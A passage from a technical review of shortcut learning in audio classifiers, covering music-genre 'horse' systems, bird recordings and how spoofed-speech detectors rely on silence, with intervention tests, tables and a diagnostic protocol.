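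Recognising individual animals is a more relevant test. In two of the *AVEX* collections, on pipits and chiffchaffs, the background noise differs by design between the training and test recordings, so an encoder that groups clips by background would match the wrong birds. Averaged over all the collections of individuals, the retrieval AUC was 0.701 for EfficientNet and 0.611 for EAT, both trained on general and animal audio. This favours supervision, but the average includes collections without the change in background, so it doesn't measure resistance to noise alone. Miron and colleagues say they know of no dataset that controls for species, noise and other confounders together.

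In ecology the background can also be useful. Chasmai and colleagues added location, season and background species to the labels, partly so that the encoder would attend to surrounding sounds. This raised the mean BirdSet AUC from 0.891 to 0.906, and the score in Peru from 0.756 to 0.801. Because some recording details could instead encourage spurious correlations, they included the option of training against those details with reversed gradients in their hyperparameter search. A link between a frog chorus and a wetland bird exists in nature and not just in the dataset, so it can remain useful at new sites in the same region. It could still mislead a survey looking for the first birds to settle outside their usual range.

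## How to tell a shortcut from ordinary domain shift

All three views rely on the same kind of evidence, a drop in accuracy on new recordings, which by itself doesn't favour any of them. For example, the bird classifiers in the 2024 contest did much worse on soundscapes than on focal recordings. If distant and overlapping calls caused the drop, more varied recordings or unlabelled audio from the new sites should help. But if the classifiers recognised owls by the quiet around them, more focal recordings of the same kind would change little.

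Shortcuts are also hard to tell from ordinary domain shift when comparing encoders. In the Earth Species Project's comparison, retrieval scores were lower on soundscapes than on focal recordings, but the drop was smaller for self-supervised encoders than for supervised ones. The self-supervised encoders may have learned fewer shortcuts, or they may work better on faint calls. Only the first explanation would be evidence against the claim that every kind of training fails on confounded data.

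### Changing what should not matter

Research on music classifiers produced some of the earliest tests in audio. Bob Sturm calls a system a "horse", after Clever Hans, if it appears to solve a problem but does not. In *Two Systems for Automatic Music Genre Recognition*, Sturm (2012) rebuilt two leading genre classifiers, which got 78% and 82% right on a standard collection. He then tested them on the Western Swing song "Big Balls in Cowtown", passed through a bank of 94 filters that could each be switched on or off. People recognise a genre on both AM and FM radio, so mild filtering should not change the answer. Both systems labelled the original as country. As the filter settings varied, one system assigned the song to each of the collection's ten genres at least once and the other to eight of them, often after changes that sounded minor.

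These results show that the classifiers depended on the balance of frequencies. But Sturm was looking for filter settings that changed the label, so the results do not show how often ordinary filtering would change it. They also do not establish that the classifiers had learned a shortcut. A classifier that was never trained on audio filtered this way might fail only because the sound was unfamiliar, which is domain shift.

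The contents of the GTZAN dataset gave more reason to suspect shortcuts. It contains 1,000 half-minute clips in ten genres, and at least 100 published works had used it by the time Sturm (2013) catalogued its contents in *The GTZAN dataset*. He found 50 exact repetitions. All 100 blues clips came from nine artists, and Bob Marley accounted for more than a third of the reggae. When Sturm put all of each artist's clips in either the training or the test data, five classifiers lost between 7 and 25 percentage points, and a system that had ranked second was no longer distinguishable from two much simpler ones.

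Recognising the artist is a plausible explanation, but separating artists also changes which clips the classifier trains on and makes the test music less familiar. Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Dixon (2019), in *Characterising Confounding Effects in Music Classification Experiments through Interventions*, therefore keep the trained system fixed and give it pairs of test sets that differ only in whether they control the suspected confounder. With many systems, they relate the ordinary score $\hat y$ to the controlled score $\hat y'$ by

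$$\hat y \approx \alpha\,\hat y' + \kappa$$

If $\alpha$ is close to 1, the confounder adds about $\kappa$ to every system's score. If $\alpha$ is far from 1 and $\kappa$ is near zero, the confounder inflates scores in proportion to their size. Controlling two confounders together and comparing the drop in score with the sum of their separate drops shows whether they overlap or reinforce each other.

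Sturm (2014), in *A Simple Method to Determine if a Music Information Retrieval System is a "Horse"*, turned irrelevant changes into a general test for confounded characteristics. The best illustration is a later study, *The "Horse" Inside* (Sturm, 2016), of a neural network that correctly sorted 190 of 206 test recordings into seven dance styles. The collection's creators intended it for learning rhythmic patterns, but each style also had a typical tempo, and a simple classifier given only the tempo reproduced many of the labels.

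Sturm changed the speed of the recordings without changing their pitch, and then the pitch without the speed. Speed changes of at most 6%, chosen separately for each recording, were enough to make every answer right or to bring accuracy down to chance. Pitch changes of up to 16% had little effect. The network also gave confident answers to plain bursts of noise, and those answers depended on how fast the bursts repeated.

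The pitch result is a fairly weak control. It suggests that not every alteration changes the network's labels, but the network's input described repetition over time and kept little information about pitch. The choice of speeds also exaggerates the effect. When Sturm instead used 32 speeds within 15% of the original, about 47% of the cha-cha versions and 66% of the waltz versions kept their labels.

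The collection, the tempo-only classifier and the interventions together are good evidence that the network used tempo. Whether tempo counts as a shortcut depends on the task. Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues consider it legitimate for identifying a dance style, since speed limits which steps are feasible, but not for identifying a rhythmic pattern, which stays the same at a slightly different speed. *How music listening programs can be easily fooled*, from Queen Mary University of London, notes that a "horse" may be good enough for a particular application.

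### Testing the part that should be uninformative

A partial-input test trains a classifier on a part of the recording that should contain no cue for the task, such as the silence between words. If the classifier does better on held-out recordings than always giving the same answer could, that part is correlated with the label. The tests on silence in clinical recordings and Sturm's tempo-only classifier both worked this way.

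Training a new classifier on the pauses tests whether the dataset contains a shortcut, not whether the clinic's classifier relies on it. In the humming room example, the new classifier would be right 95% of the time even if the clinic's classifier ignored the hum and used only the voice. To find out whether the clinic's classifier uses the hum, the tester has to change the hum in its input and see whether its output changes.

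Also, a high score suggests a shortcut only if the chosen part lacks the task cue, and breathing or missed speech can carry that cue. A low score doesn't rule out a shortcut, because a microphone that boosts certain frequencies leaves little trace in digital silence but alters the sound of every word.

Partial-input tests and interventions can give conflicting results, as they did in a study of inaudible sound in GTZAN. Using a split with faulty clips removed and no artist in both the training and test sets, Rodríguez-Algarra and colleagues got only 22.5% accuracy from content below 20 Hz, where guessing gives 10%. Yet filtering that content out of the test clips lowered one system's accuracy from 55.0% to 22.4% on the same split. Removing a cue that is this weak by itself should not lower accuracy by 33 points, unless the cue matters much more in combination with others. Much of the drop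 probably came from the unfamiliar input values that the filter produced.

### A causal graph for fake speech

Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026), in *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, give a formal account of the distinction for detectors of fake speech. They describe how a recording comes about with a causal graph, in which an arrow means that one thing influences another:

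$$M \to S,\quad M \to Z \to x,\quad M \to C_d \to x,\quad C_i \to x,\quad x \to \hat Z \to \hat S$$

The mechanism $M$ that produced the speech, a human vocal tract or a synthesiser, determines the recording's label $S$, genuine or fake. It also leaves two kinds of trace in the waveform $x$. Intrinsic traces $Z$, such as phase irregularities, come from synthesis itself. Artefacts $C_d$, such as the amount of silence around the words or the loudness of the file, come from incidental choices in one production pipeline. Codecs and telephone lines add channel effects $C_i$, which do not depend on $M$. The detector turns $x$ into an embedding $\hat Z$ and then into a decision $\hat S$.

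An ideal embedding would contain nothing about $C_d$ or $C_i$ beyond what $Z$ already implies. Rubio and colleagues say that a detector has a confounded shortcut dependency when two conditions hold:

$$C_d \not\perp S \mid \mathcal{D}_{train} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \hat Z \not\perp C_d \mid Z$$

The symbol $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of". The first condition is that the pipeline artefacts predict the label in the training data. The second is that the embedding still carries information about the artefacts once $Z$ is known. The most common form of domain shift is a change in the distribution of $C_i$, for example when the test recordings have passed through a telephone codec. A shortcut instead fails because the relation between $C_d$ and $S$ has changed.

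In the graph, a shortcut requires one condition on the data and another on the model. A partial-input test can establish only the first. The condition on the model is slightly too weak, because an embedding can contain the silence while the classifier head ignores it. That would not be a shortcut by the definition used so far, so a test should examine the classifier's decision as well as the embedding.

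The division between $C_d$ and $C_i$ also depends on the dataset. If every fake in a collection had passed through the same codec, the codec would predict the label and would belong to $C_d$. Medical recordings need a different graph because a disease does not cause background hum in a room. The arrows would run from the recording site to the sound and, through recruitment, to the share of patients.

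### Four seconds of silence

To check the first condition, Rubio and colleagues measured eleven properties of the recordings, such as the length of the opening silence, and compared their distributions in genuine and fake speech. In ASVspoof 2019, a standard collection, the properties related to silence differed strongly between the two classes in both the training and test data. The difference almost disappeared in the test data of ASVspoof 5, whose organisers trimmed silences and evened out the volume. It remained in the ASVspoof 5 training data, so adding that data to the 2019 data strengthened the link between silence and class.

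For the second condition, they altered the test recordings by adding four seconds of silence or white noise at the start or end, removing frequency bands, or changing the volume and noise level. They argue that nothing done to a finished recording can change $Z$, although some changes can hide it. If a change alters $C_d$ without hiding $Z$ and performance drops, the detector was relying on $C_d$.

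The detectors combined XLS-R, a large encoder pretrained by self-supervision on speech in many languages, with a classifier trained on labels. The researchers measured a detection cost, a weighted sum of the two kinds of error at a threshold fixed on clean recordings, and reported its relative rise:

$$\delta = \frac{C_{changed} - C_{clean}}{C_{clean}}$$

The last column below gives these rises in absolute terms. In this test, the researchers added silence to the start of the fake clips only. "Standard" augmentation adds distortion and noise to the training clips, while "broad" augmentation also trims silences and simulates rooms and codecs. A star in the original table marks the detector whose XLS-R encoder stayed frozen.

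| Training data | Encoder | Augmentation | Clean cost | Relative rise | Cost with silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | fine-tuned | standard | 0.004 | 63.7 | 0.26 |
| 2019 | frozen (starred) | standard | 0.109 | 1.4 | 0.26 |
| 2019 | fine-tuned | broad | 0.203 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 2019 and ASVspoof 5 | fine-tuned | standard | 0.006 | 15.6 | 0.10 |
| 2019 and ASVspoof 5 | fine-tuned | broad | 0.261 | −0.2 | 0.20 |

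When the fakes began with silence, the fine-tuned detector's cost rose by more than 60 times its clean value and the frozen detector's by 1.4 times, but both ended at the same level. Fine-tuning had reduced the clean cost from 0.109 to 0.004, and the relative increase is so large mainly because it is divided by that small number. Since 0.004 is rounded, the fine-tuned detector's final cost could be anywhere from 0.23 to 0.29. The silence removed all of the advantage gained from fine-tuning, which is what one would expect if fine-tuning had taught the detector to use silence.

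Absolute costs weaken two of the paper's other conclusions. Rubio and colleagues describe the detectors with broad augmentation as fully decoupled from the silence cue, yet the third detector's cost rose by 0.10. They also cite the fourth detector as proof that a larger collection does not remove the shortcut. Its cost rose by 0.09, about a third of the rise for the first detector, and it had the lowest cost of the five with silence added. The extra data seem to have reduced the dependence on silence without eliminating it.

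### Did the silence hide the speech?

The diagnosis depends on $Z$ remaining observable after the change. Rubio and colleagues argue that $Z$ does remain observable, because they add the silence outside the speech. But their detectors take fixed-length inputs of 64,600 samples (about 4.04 seconds), and the paper does not specify whether they added the silence before or after adjusting the length. If they added it first and then kept the start of each clip, only 0.04 seconds of speech would have remained, and the test would have removed nearly all of $Z$.

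Their own results suggest that this did not happen. When they added opening silence to both genuine and fake clips, the first detector's cost was again about 0.26. If the cost is scaled as usual, so that the better of accepting every clip and rejecting every clip scores 1, the detector misjudged at most about a quarter of either class. It could hardly have been that accurate using only 0.04 seconds of speech.

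Even if all the speech remained, a clip that is half silence is unusual input. The researchers acknowledge that four seconds is much longer than the silences in the training data. XLS-R is a transformer, so the padding can change how it represents the speech, and averaging over time can dilute any trace of synthesis. The broad augmentation also masks stretches of sound at random. Detectors trained with it may have performed better because their training clips already contained gaps.

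A more conservative intervention would give each fake clip an opening pause as long as one from a genuine clip, and each genuine clip a pause as long as one from a fake. This would keep pause lengths within the range the classifier was trained on and change only their relation to the label.

Rubio and colleagues also compare models with each other, expecting domain shift to harm all models to a similar degree and a shortcut to harm only those that learned it. On ASVspoof 2021, codecs raised the first detector's cost by 81% and the third's by 68%, whereas the relative increases caused by silence on the 2019 data differed by a factor of more than 100. These results come from different test sets, however, and on the 2021 data the contrast was much smaller: leading white noise raised the two costs by 67% and 25%, or about 0.20 and 0.11 in absolute terms. Similar damage across models also does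 not rule out a shortcut, since models trained on the same collection may well share one.

That ambiguity is hard to avoid at low frequencies. Removing everything below 2 kHz from both classes raised every detector's detection cost, in one case from 0.109 to about 1.85. The researchers conclude that the filtering hid genuine traces of synthesis. That is plausible, since the band contains most of the energy in speech, but the increase alone cannot rule out a shortcut in that band.

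### Planting a shortcut

A more decisive approach is to create the correlation and then reverse it. Shim, González Hautamäki and colleagues (2023) did this in *How to Construct Perfect and Worse-than-Coin-Flip Spoofing Countermeasures*, using the 2019 collection and five alterations, including MP3 compression and white noise. They altered every clip of one class and none of the other in training, then altered either the same class or the opposite one in testing.

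The table gives equal error rates (EERs) in percent for a classical statistical model and a neural network. In each pair, the first number is from altering the genuine training clips and the second from altering the fake ones. Without any alteration, the EERs were 7.92% for the statistical model and 1.39% for the neural network.

| Alteration | Statistical model, same class | Statistical model, opposite class | Neural network, same class | Neural network, opposite class |
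|---|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | 0.00 / 0.01 | 99.98 / 99.99 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 99.98 / 99.98 |
| MP3 compression | 0.00 / 0.00 | 99.99 / 97.85 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 94.00 / 99.93 |
| Coarser amplitude steps (µ-law) | 0.41 / 0.38 | 78.79 / 82.02 | 0.80 / 0.25 | 48.54 / 41.98 |
| Non-speech set to zero | 2.40 / 0.57 | 81.67 / 90.53 | 1.06 / 0.38 | 3.52 / 35.67 |
| Loudness | 7.61 / 7.83 | 8.44 / 9.00 | 1.60 / 0.66 | 20.66 / 23.86 |

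Shim and colleagues tested two neural networks but published identical equal error rates for them in every row. Their analysis of the scores gives different results for the two networks, so at least one set of error rates is probably a misprint.

An EER near 100% is very hard to attribute to domain shift. Unfamiliar noise that only obscured the speech would push the EER towards 50%, which is chance. Noise could push it higher if detectors tended to treat noisy speech as fake regardless of their training, but that tendency could reverse the ranking in only one direction. With white noise, the ranking reversed in both directions. The detectors treated noise as a sign of genuine speech after one kind of training and of fake speech after the other, so they must have learned the link in training.

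The neural network's result for zeroed non-speech is less clear. An EER of 3.52% in one direction and 35.67% in the other could reflect a weak shortcut, generally worse performance on audio with blank gaps, or both. Training a detector on unaltered speech and testing it with the alteration applied to both classes would have measured the domain shift by itself.

Shim and colleagues also estimated how much the speech and the planted cue each contributed to a score. In their regression, $d$ is the separation between genuine and fake speech and $\beta$ is the effect of the cue, both on standardised scores. The separation becomes $d + 2\beta$ when the cue agrees with the training data and $d - 2\beta$ when it is reversed. With white noise as the cue, the statistical model had $d = 0.12$ and $\beta = 0.53$, so reversing the cue gave a separation of −0.95. The noise affected the scores more than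 the speech did. With zeroed non-speech as the cue, the neural network AASIST had $d = 2.14$ and $\beta = 0.09$, so the speech still had the larger effect.

These experiments measure how readily a detector learns a cue that is always present in one class and absent from the other. They cannot show that a detector trained on the original recordings uses MP3 artefacts, because the artefacts may not correlate with class in those recordings.

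### Finding shortcuts nobody suspected

The interventions so far all require the user to already suspect a particular shortcut. Explanation methods search for candidate shortcuts by identifying which parts of a recording influence the classifier's decision. Most explain one clip at a time, which leaves the user with thousands of separate explanations.

Bolaños and colleagues summarise such explanations in words, using only the classifier's outputs. They divide each clip into 100 ms segments and repeatedly mask some of them with silence or noise. They then train a simpler model to predict the classifier's output from the pattern of masking, which gives each segment an importance score. They keep roughly the most important tenth of the clip and silence the rest. Six audio-language models then write captions for what remains. For each class, a language model condenses the captions of 30 clips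 into five concepts, and a concept counts only if at least three of the six models support it.

They tried this on the five pairs of sounds described at the start of the report, such as running liquid with a woman's speech. They counted a shortcut as learned if a classifier trained with the second sound had significantly lower recall without it. By this criterion, four of the five classifiers had learned a shortcut, and the one for dogs with a clock had not.

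Clips without the second sound may also be harder for other reasons. Subtracting the change in the classifier trained without that sound gives a rough correction:

| Target and second sound | Recall lost without the second sound, trained with it | Same comparison, trained without it | Difference | Concept found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid, female speech | 0.268 | 0.000 | 0.268 | "Speaking" |
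| Applause, laughter | 0.075 | −0.098 | 0.173 | "Laughter" |
| Car, male speech | 0.130 | 0.006 | 0.124 | "Male Speech" |
| Bird, wind | 0.176 | 0.083 | 0.093 | "Continuous Sound" |
| Dog, clock | −0.006 | −0.035 | 0.029 | none for the clock |

The correction strengthens the evidence for a shortcut in applause and weakens it for birds, but it is only approximate. Each recall has a margin of error of about 0.06, so a difference of 0.09 calculated from four recalls is uncertain. Laughter was also unfamiliar to the classifier trained without it, so that classifier's own domain shift affects the correction for applause and may make the difference too large.

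The method clearly named three of the four learned shortcuts. For wind it found only "Continuous Sound", though someone who played back the segments could have worked out what that meant. None of these concepts appeared for the classifiers trained without the second sound, and no clock-related concept appeared for dogs. One captioning model, Audio Flamingo Next, did better than the group and identified the wind, but a user could not have known beforehand which model to trust.

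Some concepts were captioning errors. The models labeled applause as "Explosion" and a small dog's cry as "Sneezing", and they probably labeled fragmented music as "Beep". A person therefore has to listen to the segments before drawing a conclusion. "Crowd Noise", however, appeared for applause even without laughter, and 21 of the 30 clips had labels related to crowds. This could be another shortcut, which an intervention could test.

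Masking short segments suits sounds that start and stop. A steady hum or a microphone's frequency response is present in every segment, so no single segment would stand out. Masking with silence is also risky if a fake-speech detector uses silence as a cue, because the mask would add that cue.

### A short protocol

The following steps adapt the procedure of Rodríguez-Algarra, Sturm and Dixon and add controls that would have settled some of the doubts above.

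1. Write down what counts as the task cue, then list everything else that might differ between the classes, such as site, device, date, loudness, silence and codec. Explanation methods can add candidates to the list.
2. Compare each candidate between the classes in the training data. For properties that are hard to measure, train a small classifier on a part of the recording without the task cue and compare it with the best constant answer.
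3. Keep the classifier and its threshold fixed, and change one candidate in the test recordings. Use values that occur in training, so that the recordings stay familiar. Make one test set where the candidate is unrelated to the label and another where the link is reversed.
4. Apply a change of similar size to something that has no link to the label. If that does as much damage, the classifier may simply be fragile.
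5. If possible, train a second classifier on data where the link is absent, through matching or by altering recordings at random, and give it the same tests. Its losses estimate how much harder the altered recordings are.
6. Report absolute error rates for each class with their margins of error, and treat a large relative rise from a tiny baseline with caution.

The clinic could record the hum alone in the humming room and mix it into recordings from the quiet room. If the classifier then labelled healthy volunteers as patients, while an equally loud hiss had little effect, it would be using the hum. If both sounds made it misclassify patients and healthy people about equally often, the errors would more likely come from the sounds masking the voice.

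## Do self-supervised models still use silence to detect fake speech?

Researchers can test the first view directly in fake-speech detection, because the standard dataset has a known shortcut that is easy to remove. Genuine clips have longer silences at both ends than fake ones. If self-supervised pretraining keeps classifiers from relying on shortcuts, a detector with a pretrained encoder should perform almost as well after those silences are trimmed.

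The fake speech comes from text-to-speech systems, which generate speech from writing, and voice conversion systems, which make one person's recorded speech sound like someone else's. The task cue is whatever trace the synthesis itself leaves in the sound.

### How the silence got into the data

The dataset is based on a collection of English speech recorded in a nearly echo-free chamber, according to *ASVspoof 2019* (2019). The training set has 2,580 genuine clips and 22,800 fakes from six systems. The test set has 7,355 genuine clips and 63,882 fakes from 13 systems, only two of which use algorithms that also appear in training.

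*Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* (Müller, Dieckmann et al., 2021) explains why the fakes have so little silence. Pauses of arbitrary length make text-to-speech systems harder to train, so developers usually trim silence from the training audio, and the systems learn to start speaking at once. Voice conversion starts from a real recording and tends to keep its pauses.

Müller and colleagues distinguish between the content of a silence and its length. A real pause contains faint room and microphone noise that a synthesiser may not reproduce, and they consider it legitimate for a detector to use this. Length is a less legitimate cue because it depends on how somebody prepared the files, and anyone can lengthen or shorten a pause.

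A small network trained only on the length of each clip's opening silence had an equal error rate (EER) of 15.1% on the test data. An LSTM (a recurrent network) trained on spectrograms of the untrimmed clips had an EER of 7.4% on untrimmed test clips and 35.3% on test clips with the silence cut from both ends.

Some of that rise could come from training the network on untrimmed clips and testing it on trimmed ones. But when they trimmed the training clips too, the same kind of network still had an EER of 27.3%. Most of the rise therefore came from removing the silence as a cue, and this network learned few other useful cues. None of their networks had self-supervised pretraining.

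### Hidden clips and trimmed tests

The organisers of the next challenge added clips without any silence to the test set without telling the 54 competing teams. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *ASVspoof 2021* that, in the task with speech sent over telephone networks, the leading systems had EERs below 10% on the ordinary clips and above 20% on those without silence. Performance fell more for text-to-speech than for voice conversion, as one would expect if the systems relied on the length of the silence.

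Automatically removing silence can also cut quiet consonants and leave abrupt joins between words, which might explain some of the drop in performance. The organisers tested four older baseline detectors on two further versions of the clips to find out which silences affected performance.

| Telephone clips | EER of the four baselines |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 9.3% to 19.3% |
| Pauses between words removed | 7.8% to 19.2% |
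| Silence at both ends removed | 33.7% to 35.0% |
| All silence removed | 33.6% to 38.0% |

Removing the pauses between words creates the most joins, yet it slightly lowered every equal error rate. The baselines must have depended on the silence at the start and end of the recordings.

Silence may also have caused false alarms on genuine speech. Another task in the challenge included genuine recordings from two other collections. With the same fakes, the winning system had an EER of 0.55% when all the genuine clips came from the 2019 source and 23.4% when they came from one of the new collections. Using only the share of silence in a clip to detect fakes gave EERs of 10.4% and 44.2% in these two comparisons. Liu, Wang and colleagues suspect that the systems had partly learned to recognise genuine speech by the amount of silence in the 2019 clips. The collections also differ in speakers and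 recording conditions, so this evidence is only suggestive.

For the next challenge, *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2025) switched to audiobooks that about 2,000 volunteers had recorded at home. The organisers scaled each development and test clip to the same peak level, cut the silence at each end at a random point and kept a random stretch of 4 to 10 seconds. This gave the silences in genuine and fake clips nearly the same distribution of lengths. The organisers did not do this to the training clips, to encourage methods that avoid the shortcut. Rubio and colleagues found that silence still predicts the label in those clips.

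### Twelve layers of a frozen encoder

In *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, Elabid and Arar tested whether using a self-supervised encoder stops a fake-speech detector from relying on silence. They used WavLM Base, a 12-layer transformer pretrained on 960 hours of unlabelled audiobooks. They froze the encoder and trained a small two-layer classifier on each layer's output, summarised over time by its mean alone or by its mean and standard deviation. Because the encoder was frozen, any reliance on silence must come from training the classifier on labels, but the classifier can only use silence if the encoder's output preserves information about it.

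Trimming removed everything at both ends of a clip that was more than 40 dB quieter than its loudest moment. Each classifier was trained on either untrimmed or trimmed clips and tested on both. The table gives EERs on ASVspoof 2019 for five of the layers, using the average and standard deviation.

| Layer | Trained untrimmed, tested untrimmed | Trained untrimmed, tested trimmed | Trained trimmed, tested untrimmed | Trained trimmed, tested trimmed |
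|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2% | 20.7% | 12.1% | 16.0% |
| 2 | 2.8% | 15.5% | 10.3% | 11.9% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 7.8% | 5.4% | 6.0% |
| 5 | 1.4% | 8.3% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| 6 | 2.4% | 10.2% | 4.5% | 5.3% |

The first column of results shows the usual benchmark score, with silence left in both the training and test clips. The second shows the score when silence is left in the training clips but removed from the test clips. Removing it raised the EER by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points across all 12 layers and both kinds of summary.

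Some of that increase could be harm that trimming does to any detector, for example by cutting off a faint first consonant. The classifiers trained on trimmed clips are a control because they had little opportunity to learn the cue. Trimming their test clips raised the EER by only 0.1 to 4.1 points. At layer 4, the increase was 6.27 points for the classifier trained on untrimmed clips and 0.62 points for the one trained on trimmed clips. The difference of 5.65 points, called the interaction, estimates the effect of training with the silence. It is approximate because untrimmed clips are unfamiliar to the classifier trained on trimmed clips, which may hide some of the harm from trimming.

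The last column gives results for a classifier trained and tested on clips with most of the silence removed. At layer 4, its EER is 6.0%, which is 4.5 points worse than the benchmark score but 1.8 points better than the classifier trained on untrimmed clips. So the speech in these clips contains enough evidence for fairly accurate detection, and training on untrimmed clips made the first classifier less able to use that evidence.

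Detection again worsened most for text-to-speech attacks. The EER for one of them, A10, rose from about 3–4.5% with untrimmed clips to 20–29% when both training and test clips were trimmed. Elabid and Arar cite earlier work that links this to the speech generator in A10, whose output lacks silence at either end. *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing* (2023) found that an older detector trained with silence tended to call any speech without silence fake. When trained without silence, the detector accepted many more of the A10 fakes as genuine.

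### Which layers depend on silence most

Researchers often rank an encoder's layers by detection accuracy to find which ones represent traces of synthesis. If the test clips contain a shortcut, the ranking partly reflects how useful each layer is for exploiting the shortcut.

Elabid and Arar compared the rankings from the first and last columns with Kendall's $\tau$, which counts the pairs of layers that keep their order and the pairs that swap:

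$$\tau = \frac{n_{same} - n_{swapped}}{n_{same} + n_{swapped}}$$

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. On ASVspoof 2019 it was 0.58, which means that 52 of the 66 pairs among the twelve layers kept their order and 14 swapped. Layer 5 stayed first, while layer 1 fell from sixth to last and layer 2 from fifth to tenth.

The early layers likely fell because they represent the traces of synthesis less well, so their classifiers have less other evidence to use. They do not represent silence better than the other layers do. Linear models could predict the length of the opening silence about equally well from every layer checked in detail, explaining about 74% of its variance.

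A 40 dB threshold also leaves some silence behind. A simple classifier given only measurements of the silence remaining after trimming had an EER of 33% to 36%, clearly better than chance. When Elabid and Arar trimmed everything more than 15 dB below the loudest moment, removing silence from only the test clips worsened performance by 11.2 to 19.1 points at layers 3 to 5, compared with 6.3 to 10.2 points at 40 dB. The best layer moved from 5 to 6, and $\tau$ fell to about 0.4. The 15 dB threshold may also have removed breaths and weak speech, so the 40 dB results are easier to interpret even if they underestimate the dependence on silence.

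### When padding changes the speech

Software often adds zeros to short clips so that all its inputs have the same length. In WavLM Base this changes how the encoder represents the speech itself. Its first layer normalises each channel $c$ of its output:

$$\tilde{x}_{c,t} = \frac{x_{c,t} - \mu_c}{\sigma_c}$$

The mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$ are computed over every time step $t$ of the input, including the added zeros. More padding therefore shifts and rescales the values for the speech, even though the speech samples themselves don't change.

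At layer 4, padding clips to four seconds changed the features by an average of 31% of their size for untrimmed clips and 44% for trimmed ones, which are shorter and need more padding. An attention mask, which makes the later layers ignore the padding, reduced these figures to 15% and 34%. It could not reduce them further because normalisation happens before the mask applies. Elabid and Arar avoided the problem by processing each clip at its own length.

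Padding did not consistently raise or lower the error in the two configurations compared, and detecting fake speech from the amount of padding alone worked poorly, with EERs of 42% to 49%. Padding matters mainly for experiments on silence, because adding digital silence to a clip also changes how an encoder of this type represents the speech. A rise in errors therefore does not by itself show that the detector was using the length of the silence. Rubio and colleagues added silence to clips for XLS-R, and whether that encoder has the same weakness depends on how it normalises its input.

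### Recordings from the internet

Elabid and Arar also tested every classifier on In-the-Wild, a collection of 19,963 genuine and 11,816 fake clips of public figures from public sources. Its fake clips tend to open with more silence than its genuine ones (medians of 0.24 and 0.00 seconds), the reverse of the ASVspoof 2019 test data (0.05 and 0.77 seconds). A classifier trained on the 2019 silences alone had EERs of 49% to 58% on In-the-Wild, no better than guessing.

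Trimming silence from only the In-the-Wild test clips changed the EER by at most 1.1 points, whereas a detector misled by silence might be expected to improve much more. At layer 4, trimming the test clips lowered the EER from 18.3% to 17.6%, and trimming the training clips as well lowered it to 15.1%. Trimming both helped in most layers, but with only 54 speakers in each class, the improvement exceeded sampling error in only 11 of the 24 configurations.

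The EER at layer 4 rose from 1.5% on ASVspoof 2019 to 18.3% on In-the-Wild. Trimming the silence at the ends of clips recovered only about three of those 17 points, so this silence explains a small part of the increase. New synthesis methods, background noise, compression and other shortcuts could contribute to the rest.

The EER may also understate the problem. If a detector treats a missing pause as a sign that speech is fake, it will give nearly every genuine In-the-Wild clip a more suspicious score. The EER would not reflect any part of this shift that the fake clips share, but a detector with a threshold fixed on the 2019 data could produce many false alarms.

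### A direction for silence

Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence Subspace Projection*, looked for silence inside the encoders without training a classifier. They recorded which neurons in XLS-R and HuBERT respond strongly to genuine speech and which to fake speech. The difference between these two patterns, scaled to length one, is a vector $\hat r_{fake}$ that points from genuine towards fake. They found a second direction in the same way by comparing silent stretches at the ends of clips with the rest of the audio. They then measured how much of the first direction lies along the second:

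$$E = \lVert Q^{\top}\hat r_{fake}\rVert^2$$

The columns of $Q$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the directions for the factor under study. Silence has only one such direction, so $E$ is the squared cosine of the angle between the two. The table gives $E$ for XLS-R as a percentage, first for the frozen encoder and then after three kinds of further training on genuine and fake speech.

| XLS-R encoder | ASVspoof 2019 test data | In-the-Wild |
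|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 14.1 | 0.3 |
| Fine-tuned on ASVspoof 2019 | 30.0 | 9.9 |
| Fine-tuned on ASVspoof 5 | 18.6 | 1.5 |
| Trained on a large mixture of fake-speech data | 22.1 | about 1.1 |

Frozen HuBERT gave similar values, 13.0 and 0.5. A value of 14.1 corresponds to an angle of about 68 degrees and a value of 0.3 to about 87 degrees, which is almost perpendicular. These percentages describe how similar the contrast between real and fake speech is to the contrast between silence and sound in a given dataset. They do not mean that silence accounts for 14% of a detector's decisions or accuracy, since a frozen encoder makes no decisions. Xiao and colleagues warn that some of the value may come from other factors correlated with silence.

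Squaring removes the sign, so the low values for In-the-Wild mean that the two contrasts are only weakly related, whether positively or negatively. This is consistent with the small effect of trimming those clips.

Fine-tuning on the 2019 data doubled the share on that dataset and raised it from almost nothing to 9.9% on In-the-Wild, where the cue is of no use. More varied training data limited the increase, but even the large mixture of fake speech left the share on the 2019 data above its starting value. The same training kept most other properties of the signal, such as the balance between frequency bands, close to their original level. This is some evidence that broader supervision does not remove a shortcut by itself.

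### Better detection of unfamiliar fakes

Strong evidence also supports self-supervised models. The winner of the ASVspoof 2021 contest on compressed fake speech had an EER of 15.6%. Liu, Wang and colleagues report that detectors with self-supervised encoders soon afterwards lowered the EER to 2.9% on the same test.

In *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes*, Lopez, Stemmer and Cordourier Maruri (2025) fine-tuned several pretrained encoders on the untrimmed ASVspoof 2019 data and tested them on other collections, including the hidden clips without silence. Three of the encoders below are self-supervised, but OpenAI's Whisper was trained on labelled recordings to transcribe speech.

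| Encoder | ASVspoof 2019 | 2021 telephone clips | Same task, silence removed | In-the-Wild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLS-R, 300 million parameters | 1.6% | 3.1% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| XLS-R, 1 billion parameters | 0.7% | 4.0% | 10.4% | 4.8% |
| WavLM Large | 0.6% | 5.3% | 15.5% | 15.1% |
| Whisper, medium | 6.2% | 9.5% | 20.3% | 25.7% |

Without the silence, every encoder's EER was two to three times as high. Even so, the smaller XLS-R model had an EER of 9.2% on clips without silence, compared with 34% to 38% for the four older baselines. Its EER was about the same as that of the best baseline on clips with silence.

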